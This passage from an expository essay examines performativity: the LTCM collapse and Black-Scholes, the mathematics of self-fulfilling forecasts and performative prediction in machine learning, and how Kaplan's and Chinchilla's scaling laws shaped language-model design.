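The collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 shows how imitation can have a similar effect. The fund, whose partners included Scholes and Merton, looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices had drifted apart. It bought the cheaper asset, sold the more expensive one and waited for the gap to close. Such trades themselves help to close the gap, as MacKenzie explains in *Fear in the Markets* (London Review of Books).

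The fund made large profits in its first years, and other firms began making the same trades. At first this helped, since more traders closed the gaps faster. But the gaps also became smaller, so earning the old returns required more borrowing, and many firms now held the same positions. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Firms that had lost money there sold what they could, including positions unrelated to Russia. The gaps widened, causing losses for everyone else with the same positions and forcing some of them to sell too. The fund lost 44% of its capital that month. In September, 14 banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

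The fund had spread its money over many kinds of trade, assuming that they would rarely all lose at once. Suppose it had ten positions, each of which typically gained or lost $10 million in a month. If they moved independently, gains and losses would partly cancel out, and the total would typically change by about $32 million. With a correlation of 0.7, where 1 means that they always move together, the figure would be about $85 million. Firms that hold the same ten positions and have to sell them at the same time can create that correlation, even if the assets are otherwise unrelated.

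MacKenzie puts more weight on this imitation than on the popular explanation that the partners trusted their models blindly. On his account, the fund's collapse is a less clear case of counterperformativity than the 1987 crash. Portfolio insurers sold because they were following a model, whereas many of the fund's imitators may have copied its trades, or thought of them independently, without using its models. Russia's default would also have widened some of the gaps by itself, as frightened investors moved their money into the safest assets. Hedge funds don't publish their positions, so nobody can say how much of the widening imitators caused.

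### What survived

The crash discredited the idea that one volatility fits every option on the same asset, but traders still use the formula to convert prices into implied volatilities. This makes it easier to compare dozens of options with different strike prices and expiry dates. MacKenzie and Bamford think the model's clearest effect was to make traders talk in terms of volatility. At O'Connor and Associates, a Chicago trading firm, managers told traders at the morning meeting whether to buy or sell volatility. Investors can now trade implied volatility directly, through futures on the VIX index.

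The argument behind the formula has also lasted. Banks still price new kinds of derivatives by working out what it would cost to copy them with a portfolio of simpler assets, and they hedge with that portfolio. They often use other models of how prices move, including some that allow for jumps or changing volatility.

In MacKenzie's terms, the model is still performative in the generic and effective senses, since traders use it every day and it shapes how they compare and hedge options. The Barnesian effect, if there was one, was confined to the years when implied volatility was nearly the same at every strike price. A trader who enters a volatility of 30% for one strike price and 20% for another gets the market price of both options from the formula, but only because she chose the volatilities to match those prices.

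## The mathematics of predictions that change outcomes

In the earlier example of the 1987 crash, portfolio insurers assumed a volatility of 20%, and their own trading raised it to 40%. Perhaps no figure would still have been right once they all acted on it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the general problem in 1928. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued that accurate economic forecasting is impossible because a forecast with enough authority and reach changes the economic activity it is about. In 1954, *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani) showed that this conclusion doesn't follow in the case of prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts.

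### Forecasts that come true once published

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which forecasters keep to themselves, from public ones, which people can react to. Suppose a candidate's supporters get complacent when she looks likely to win. If a newspaper forecasts that she will win 60% of the vote, some of them stay at home and she gets 54%. If it forecasts 50%, more of them vote and she gets 58%. The first forecast is too high and the second too low. If her vote changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast in between must be right. If the relationship is linear, that forecast is 55.7%.

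The general argument is easiest to see on a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis, both running from 0% to 100%. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal, and a curve shows the result of publishing each possible forecast. The curve cannot start below the diagonal, because no result is lower than 0%, and it cannot end above the diagonal, because no result is higher than 100%. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true when published.

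If R(P) is the outcome after someone publishes the forecast P, then a correct public forecast satisfies P = R(P). Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point of R. One exists if R is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, and bounded, meaning outcomes stay within fixed limits.

The proof gives forecasters little help in finding the right number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that they would have to know R, which includes knowing how far people will believe them. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

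Palacio-Vera's model has two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In a group with many hermits, a forecaster who could predict correctly in private can also do so in public, even without knowing how much people believe her. If everyone is a tracker, her credibility matters more. As long as people fully believe her, she can correctly predict in public something she could not have predicted in private.

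### A worked example

Suppose the price of a crop will rise by 10% next year if nobody publishes a forecast. If a forecaster publishes a figure of θ (theta) per cent, the actual rise in per cent is:

outcome = 10 + εθ

Here ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people respond. Forecasting a higher price raises the price if ε is positive, perhaps because buyers stock up, and lowers it if ε is negative, perhaps because farmers plant more.

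With ε = 0.5, a forecast of 20 comes true, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. A forecast of 10 would be right if the forecaster kept it private, but publishing it yields 15. Suppose she then retrains, which here means publishing the latest outcome as her next forecast. Publishing 15 yields 17.5, publishing 17.5 yields 18.75, and her forecasts approach 20.

With ε = −1.5, the fixed point is 4, so a correct public forecast exists. But if she starts from 10, retraining gives her −5, then 17.5, then −16.25, each further from 4 than the last.

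| ε | Forecast that comes true | Retraining from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 15, 17.5, 18.75 … approaches 20 |
| −0.5 | 6.67 | 5, 7.5, 6.25 … approaches 6.67 |
| −1.5 | 4 | −5, 17.5, −16.25 … diverges |
| 1 | None | 20, 30, 40 … diverges |

In the last row, the outcome is always 10 points above the forecast, so no forecast can be right. The 1954 result doesn't apply because the formula doesn't limit how far the price can rise.

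Retraining more cautiously can help. With ε = −1.5, a forecaster who moves only halfway from her last forecast to the latest outcome publishes 10, then 2.5, 4.4 and 3.9, and soon settles at 4. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a method for machine-learning models that similarly slows retraining to prevent large jumps.

### Positive feedback and Barnesian performativity

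Positive feedback is easy to confuse with Barnesian performativity, the case where using a model makes it more accurate. MacKenzie's definition requires comparing how well the same forecast fits with and without its use:

| ε | Forecast | Error if private | Error if published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Counterperformativity |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0 | Barnesian |
| −1.5 | 10 | 0 | 15 | Counterperformativity |
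| −1.5 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Barnesian |

With positive feedback, publishing a forecast of 10% makes it wrong when it would otherwise have been right. With negative feedback, publishing a forecast of 4% lowers the price rise from 10% to 4%, so a forecast that would have been wrong becomes right. The sign of the feedback therefore doesn't determine whether publication makes a forecast more accurate. Publication improves accuracy if it moves the outcome towards the forecast by less than twice the gap that would have existed between them without publication.

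Retraining makes real cases harder to judge because the forecast changes as well as the outcome. As the forecaster raises her forecast from 10% to 20%, her error shrinks from 5 percentage points to almost nothing. In this example she is both learning about the market and shaping it, but an observer might think she was doing only one of these. To tell how much her forecasts changed the price, the observer would need to know that the price would have risen by 10% without them.

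### Models that change their own data

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's data come from a source that the model doesn't affect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. In the paper, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people use that model. For example, if a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

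The framework scores a model by its loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. It has three main definitions:

- **Performative risk:** PR(θ) is the average loss of model θ on D(θ), the data that its own use produces.
- **Performatively stable:** a model is stable if no other available model has a lower average loss on the data that the stable model produces. Retraining on those data gives the same model again.
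- **Performatively optimal:** a model is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Each model has to be judged on the data that it would itself produce.

In the crop example with ε = 0.5, a forecast of 20 is both stable and optimal, since its error is zero. Stable and optimal forecasts can differ when outcomes are partly random. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188), because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

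Forecasts that influence outcomes are a problem for anyone who rewards forecasters for accuracy. Proper scoring rules are payment schemes under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe, provided their forecasts have no influence. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that when forecasts do have influence, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the probabilities that result from publishing it. A forecaster who understands her influence can therefore earn more by publishing a number she knows will be wrong.

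### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters differ by some amount, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. (The difference between two sets of data is the "earth mover's distance", roughly how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.)
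- γ (gamma) is the strong convexity of the loss, a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β (beta) is its smoothness, a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

If the loss curves sharply, each dataset has a clear best model, and a small change in the data changes that model only a little. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if εβ/γ is below 1.

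For squared error in the crop example, γ and β are both 2, so the sensitivity, |ε|, has to be below 1. With ε = 0.5 the condition holds, and the distance from 20 halves each time. With ε = −1.5 the sensitivity is 1.5, and the distance from 4 grows by half each time.

Retraining may still converge when the condition fails, but it isn't guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues constructed counterexamples for each assumption. In one, the loss is linear, and retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

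They also simulated a bank that retrains its credit model while applicants adjust details such as their number of credit lines. The applicants' records were real, but the researchers had to assume how people would react to the model. The simulation can illustrate the theory but can't show how sensitive real applicants are to the model.

### Why a stable model can be a bad one

A stable model looks good on the data it produces, but those data don't show how well a different model would have done on the data it produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

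*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a formula that can be applied to a start-up whose investors follow a published forecast of its success. The true chance of success is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who randomly alternates between 50% and slightly more will be right on average, because about half of such companies succeed. But her forecasts are no better than guesses at telling which ones will succeed, and her average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example.

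If she forecast 0%, 1% of the companies would succeed, and if she forecast 100%, 99% would. Her error would be 0.01 either way, so accuracy gives her no reason to prefer one forecast to the other, although the companies would care a great deal which she chose.

Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found that this guarantee is often too loose to be useful. They constructed a case in which, when the data's sensitivity to the model is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining reliably converges to the only stable model, which is the worst one available.

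### Performative power

A company can lower its model's performative risk by learning (fitting current data better) or by steering (changing people's behaviour so that they are easier to predict). Performative power measures how much the company can steer people. It is the largest effect that any change the company could make to its algorithm would have on a chosen outcome for the average user.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with Google's influence on visits to a rival shopping-comparison site. In online experiments, consistently moving the top search result down cut its traffic by as much as 66%. They assume the effect is a fifth smaller for the second result, and use the smaller figure for both to be cautious. They also suppose Google supplies 80% of the site's search visitors, and 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two results. Multiplying these gives 0.8 ×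 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30% of the site's traffic. The experiments measured only the 66%. The other numbers are assumptions, although the European Commission reported a share of up to 82% for Google in 2012.

Performative power measures how large an effect a company's models can have, so it concerns what MacKenzie calls effective performativity. It doesn't indicate whether the effect makes the models more accurate, but measuring the effect's size helps with Ortmann's complaint that MacKenzie never specified how large an effect has to be to count.

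### Recent advances

Perdomo's 2025 paper removes one of the main restrictions on the earlier results, that people's responses must not jump. Jumps are common in practice. School counsellors, for instance, often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed threshold. Suppose counsellors help everyone whose forecast is below 50%, and a particular pupil will graduate only if she gets help. If her forecast is 49%, she gets help and graduates, but if it is 51%, she gets no help and drops out, so no single forecast is right.

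Perdomo's solution is to randomise. If half of such pupils get a forecast just below 50% and the other half get 50%, half of the whole group graduates, which matches the average forecast. He proved that an algorithm can always efficiently find forecasts that are right on average in this way. The algorithm doesn't need R in advance, because it learns from the outcomes of earlier forecasts.

However, the guarantee covers only tests that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically. Sorting these pupils by their exact forecasts would show that everyone just below 50% graduated and everyone at 50% dropped out. Randomising the forecasts also means deciding at random who gets help.

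Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, studied whether a model that works on a sample will work on a wider population when both react to it. For example, an app's developers might test predictions on existing users and then apply them to potential users. In the worst case, existing users fulfil the predictions while potential users do the opposite, so the test results are good but misleading. Rodemann and colleagues proved limits on how large the errors can be. They also found that the more a model changes the world, the less its developers can learn from the data. Surprisingly, retraining on samples that the model has already distorted can tighten those limits.

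They illustrated their results with real data on using predictions to assign people to job training. But most of the progress in these two papers is theoretical, and measuring how people respond to a model remains difficult. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that researchers need records of the predictions as well as the outcomes, and even these may not be enough. If a model always gives similar people similar forecasts, researchers cannot separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the characteristics it was based on. Randomising some of the forecasts solves this problem.

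### What the framework leaves out

The basic framework assumes that using the same model θ always produces the same distribution of data, D(θ). Options traders had the same Black-Scholes formula before and after the 1987 crash but priced options differently, so no single D(θ) can describe both periods. Researchers have extended the framework to systems in which past models affect current responses, but someone still has to specify what that effect is.

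Performative prediction also explains little about why people respond as they do. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of a related field, contrasts performative prediction, which assumes that responses change smoothly, with approaches that model what people want. The crop formula, for example, uses a single number for the response to a forecast, so it can't distinguish buyers stocking up from farmers planting less. A government that wanted to stabilise the price would need to know which was happening.

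Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that their framework doesn't capture MacKenzie's work, because in his case the practice of applying economic theory, rather than the model's predictions, changed markets. That seems only partly right. Black's printed sheets gave traders specific prices to act on, much as a forecast would. But the formula also made options look less like gambling and became part of the rules on trading, and neither effect depended on a particular predicted price.

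*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects more broadly that researchers treat performativity as a technical problem to be solved by finding an equilibrium, when it calls for institutions to stay involved. The start-up example partly supports this, since no measure of accuracy can settle whether the companies ought to succeed. The paper's claim that all machine-learning systems in use are at least effectively performative is less convincing. A model can be in use without changing anything, as when estate agents quote the rent formula but price houses as before.

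## Scaling laws as rules for designing AI models

Before training a large language model, developers have to decide how big to make it and how much text to train it on. Full training runs are so expensive that developers can usually do only one. They therefore train many small models first, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and use it to predict how well larger models would do.

Using the Black-Scholes formula could change option prices because traders set those prices. A scaling law predicts how well a language model will predict text, and it can influence what it describes in a less obvious way, because people have used scaling laws since 2020 to help decide which models to build.

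### Loss, parameters and tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, its loss at that point is −ln(p). A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

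Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the training text, called the training loss. As long as each passage is used only once, the training loss is also a fair guide to how well the model predicts new text.

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With a fixed compute budget, doubling the parameters therefore means halving the tokens.

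### The formula and its corrections

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
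- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

The corrected values come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered the results of 240 training runs from the position and colour of dots in a published chart. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that the published β was rounded so heavily that it made the data term about 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The published values imply that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected values imply about 20, which agrees with the two other methods in the 2022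 paper.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has held up since. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but still got a ratio of about 20 whichever counts they used. The individual constants are less certain. The corrected B, for example, has a standard error of 1,293.

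### Two rules for spending compute

Two years before the DeepMind study, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, had given different advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They concluded that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens only as compute to the power 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both powers are about 0.5.

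| Increase in compute | Parameters (Kaplan) | Tokens (Kaplan) | Parameters (Hoffmann) | Tokens (Hoffmann) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. The table compares both with OpenAI's GPT-3. The table's last three columns are the corrected formula's predictions for models trained on DeepMind's data.

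| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from a lack of data. According to the formula, 1% more text would have helped it nearly three times as much as 1% more parameters, whereas for Chinchilla the two would have helped about equally. To lower its loss from 2.00 to Chinchilla's 1.97 without more text, Gopher would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters, eight times as many as it had.

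Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, answering 67.6% correctly compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Part of that gain may have come from a better training algorithm, which the team had also adopted for Chinchilla. In a smaller test, the team trained two models with the same settings and the same amount of compute. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to what Kaplan's rule gave for that much compute, and the other had 2.80 billion. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

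### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan's team because of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, however short.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by first reproducing the mistake. They copied the main features of Kaplan's setup, got a similar result, and then changed one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the results were:

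| Setup | Power for parameters | Increase in parameters for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Like Kaplan's | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
| Also counting the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Also tuning the training settings for each size | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

(Kaplan's team had originally found 0.88, which they reduced to 0.73 with a correction for the number of tokens processed in each step.)

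The last layer turns the model's internal calculations into probabilities. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the largest models in the experiment but by about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens, by which time some of the small models should have finished training. These models needed extra text to get through it, so the best amount of data appeared to grow slowly as models got bigger. Lowering the learning rate to suit each run only moved the power from 0.60 to 0.57, although Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that Kaplan's failure to do this was the cause.

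*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also traces much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the model can use, because doing so gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws". These parameters are a large share of the total in a small model, so omitting them helped make the law a worse guide to designing models.

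Kaplan and colleagues warned in the 2020 paper itself that two of their equations would contradict each other at around 9 × 10²³ operations, because the data grew too slowly to support the predicted loss. They suggested that models might by then have learned everything reliable that text could teach them. Gopher used about 6 × 10²³ operations, near that point, and training Chinchilla showed that models could still gain plenty from more text.

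### How designs followed the rules

A mistaken rule can provide better evidence of influence than a correct one, because developers whose designs match a correct rule may have worked them out independently. Developers who had found the best design by trial and error would have had no reason to train models on as little data for their size as GPT-3.

GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on close to the number of tokens that Kaplan's rule recommends. For GPT-3's compute, the 2020 paper's equation gives about 280 billion tokens, and OpenAI used 300 billion. For Gopher's, it gives about 330 billion, and DeepMind also used 300 billion. Porian and colleagues say the law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Some developers may have copied GPT-3, in which case the law influenced them indirectly. They may also have found it easier to add parameters than to collect more text.

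Designs changed again after Chinchilla. These ratios come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a dataset compiled by a research organisation that tracks AI models:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 2 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 22 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 19 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 214 |
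| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 33 billion | 554 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 438 |

The ratios near 20 in 2023 are what we would expect if developers were following the Chinchilla rule. A general preference for smaller models would not explain why developers stopped near that figure.

The later ratios have another cause, the surge in demand after the release of ChatGPT. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, distinguishes this from the switch to the Chinchilla rule. The rule minimises loss for a given amount of *training* compute, but a company also pays every time someone uses the model, and smaller models are cheaper to run.

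Developers can use the corrected formula to estimate when a smaller model would save compute. A model with 35 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much. It would therefore save compute overall once users had put about 2.5 trillion tokens through it. Developers can use the formula this way while ignoring the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so the later models don't show that developers stopped believing the law.

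According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by August 2025 recent models that anyone can download were trained on about 20 times as much data per active parameter as the Chinchilla rule prescribes. (Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, which in many newer models is only some of them.) *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that small models with extra training are also better when developers plan to have a model attempt each problem many times.

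Developers still often train their largest models near the compute-optimal ratio, according to Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. They studied a popular method of finding that ratio, which Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and others have used. Researchers train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a symmetrical curve to their losses, and take its lowest point as the best size. The true curve is usually lopsided, so the fitted curve's lowest point can be in the wrong place. Using data from Meta's Llama 3 project, Czech and colleagues estimated that the method would overestimate the best number of training tokens by about 60% at the scale of the 405-billion-parameter model, and that following it would have wasted 6.5% of the training compute, worth about $1.4 million.

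The case for effective performativity is strong because developers used the laws, and the models they built changed when the advice changed. Leading companies no longer publish the sizes of most of their models, so it is less clear how closely their newest designs follow any published law. Erdil had to estimate the sizes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their speed and price.

### What belief could not change

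Kaplan's rule was wrong, and widespread use did not make it correct. Developers followed its recommended balance of model size and training data for two years, but a smaller model trained on more data still reached a lower loss for the same compute.

This is close to a real version of MacKenzie's thought experiment about an option formula that was off by a factor of two, an error he argued arbitrage would soon have exposed. Anyone who doubted Kaplan's rule could also have profited by building a better model for the same money, but they first had to train hundreds of smaller models to test the rule and then risk a large budget on the result. A mistake in a scaling law can therefore last longer than a mistake in the price of a heavily traded option.

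Whether Kaplan's rule was Barnesian depends on its target system, much as Ortmann argued for Black-Scholes. The rule could be read in 2020 as a forecast that developers would put most of their extra compute into larger models. That forecast came true for a while, partly because developers followed the rule, so on this reading its performativity was Barnesian. But the paper's main claim was a conditional one about which model size gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and developers' use of the rule had no apparent effect on whether that claim was true.

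Once developers have fixed a model's design, training settings and training text, the loss it reaches doesn't seem to depend on what they expect. Their expectations matter earlier, when they choose which models to train. Belief in scaling may also persuade companies to spend more on compute, but a larger budget moves a model along the curve relating compute to loss without changing the curve itself.

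### Three ways the law might improve its own fit

A scaling law could still come to fit the models of its time better because people use it. The system it describes would then be all the large models that developers build, including those with different designs.

Developers might choose designs that follow smooth curves. Czech and colleagues report that researchers use scaling laws to compare designs at small scale before a full training run. Suppose one design has losses of 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8 at three increasing sizes, and another has losses of 3.2, 3.2 and 2.5. A team that can test only the first two sizes will pick the first design and never learn that the second does better at the largest size. If many teams choose this way, the large models they build will follow smooth curves more closely than the models they could have built, which would be Barnesian performativity. But teams mainly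 want a low loss, and nobody has measured how often they reject a good design because its curve is irregular.

If a training run has a higher loss than the scaling law predicts, engineers may also look for a bug or a bad setting and fix it, which brings the loss back down towards the prediction. Porian and colleagues' experiments show that this could work, since tuning the settings for each model size lowered the losses of small models, and the results fitted a power law fairly well. The effect would be Barnesian if the engineers would otherwise have missed the problem. It would only correct losses that are too high, because engineers don't try to fix a model that does better than predicted.

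Unlike fixing a run, leaving it out of the data improves the fit without changing any model, so it isn't performativity. Kaplan and colleagues excluded single-layer networks from some of their fits, and Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs with unusually high losses. There may be good reasons for such exclusions.

Finally, rival methods may never get a full test. Nearly all the large language models discussed here are transformers, a type of neural network. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a project for testing how researchers fit scaling laws, notes that less-studied kinds of model mostly lack established rules of thumb. A company therefore has good reason to choose a transformer with a well-tested law over an unfamiliar method without one. Each new transformer then adds to the evidence that transformers scale well, while the rival method still has no record.

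This resembles Merton's example of workers shut out of unions, because the exclusion removes the evidence that might have ended it. It is the hardest of the three to check, since there are no results to compare for a method nobody has trained at scale. If it happens, it is effective performativity. It would protect the claim that transformers are the best way to use more compute, without making the formula for transformers more accurate.

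### How following the rule can weaken it

If every developer used 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data would always grow together. Researchers would see the loss fall but couldn't tell how much each contributed, so they couldn't predict the loss at another ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests the designs of 24 published studies for this problem, and 13 fail. Some used only a single ratio. The problem is similar to the echo chambers of performative prediction, where retraining on a model's own data reveals little about the alternatives. Mistakes in the scaling law become harder to find, although the law itself doesn't become less accurate.

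The supply of text is a better candidate for counterperformativity. The formula assumes that every training token is new. Under Hoffmann's rule, 1,000 times the compute requires 32 times as much text, compared with 6.5 times under Kaplan's. Developers who follow Hoffmann's rule therefore run out of new text sooner and have to repeat what they have. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens.

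*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a revised formula for this situation. It accounts for the number of times the model is trained on the same data and adds a term for overfitting, which happens when a model learns the details of its training text too closely to do well on other text. When text is plentiful and the model is trained on it only once, the formula reduces to the 2022 version. The revised formula did best in 16 of 18 tests of extrapolating to more compute or more data.

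If developers have to repeat text because they followed the 2022 rule, then following it has made the 2022 formula less accurate for the models they build. But the move to small models trained on huge amounts of text would have used up the supply of new text anyway. The formula is still as accurate as it was for models that see each token once.

### Where the exponents come from

If the exponents α and β depend on the nature of text, belief has less room to influence them. A toy calculation shows how α could depend on text. Suppose language contains a vast number of patterns, and the k-th most common one appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.35. Suppose also that a model with N parameters learns only the N most common patterns. The frequencies of the patterns it misses add up to a total roughly proportional to 1/N^0.35. The loss from limited size then follows a power law with an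 exponent of 0.35, close to the fitted α, and each doubling of the parameters removes about a fifth of that loss.

Serious theories are more elaborate but often work similarly. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) describes earlier work showing that power laws in data statistics produce power laws in learning for a simpler kind of model. It then derives exponents for language models from two properties of the tasks in their training data: how quickly the patterns shared between tasks weaken, and how much of the useful information is in the strongest patterns. In this theory, whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, limits performance. The 2022 formula is a special case that applies when the two are balanced.

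These theories count against a Barnesian reading of the formula, but they are not decisive. They derive a power law in the loss by assuming one in the data. Several theories also lead to formulas of the same general shape, so getting the shape right does little to confirm any one of them. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that mathematical results for much simpler cases point to exponents of about 0.5, well above the values they fitted.

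Porian and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on belief. They could produce Kaplan's answer or Hoffmann's by changing the setup, whatever they expected to find. Hoffmann and colleagues also repeated their analysis on other data, and the power for the growth in parameters was 0.50 for a different collection of web text and 0.53 for computer code. Developers can change the law that applies to them by choosing different text. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a finding that higher-quality data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. But the law changes because the text is different, and the new law would also hold for a developer who had never heard of scaling laws.

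### What the loss leaves out

A scaling law that predicts loss accurately may still be a poor guide to how useful a model is. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2023) argues that a single measure of performance can hide differences between the people who use a model. As a system gains users, it serves more communities, which may want different things from it. Diaz and Madaio propose that researchers also plot how performance changes as the group of people used to evaluate a model grows.

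Average loss can mislead. Suppose 90% of the test text is in standard English and 10% is in a regional dialect. A larger model reduces the loss on standard English from 2.0 to 1.8, but the loss on the dialect rises from 2.5 to 2.6. The average falls from 2.05 to 1.88, so the scaling law appears to hold even though the model has become worse for speakers of the dialect. Diaz and Madaio also think that communities can disagree about what counts as good output, and breaking the loss down by group would not settle that disagreement.

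Their argument shows that a falling loss doesn't guarantee improvement for everyone. It is consistent with the formula's claim about average loss, and it doesn't show that larger models have in fact become worse for particular groups. It matters for performativity because developers who choose designs by their predicted loss are optimizing for whatever the loss measures. The law can then be effective and accurate about loss even if the broader belief that bigger models are better for everyone is false.

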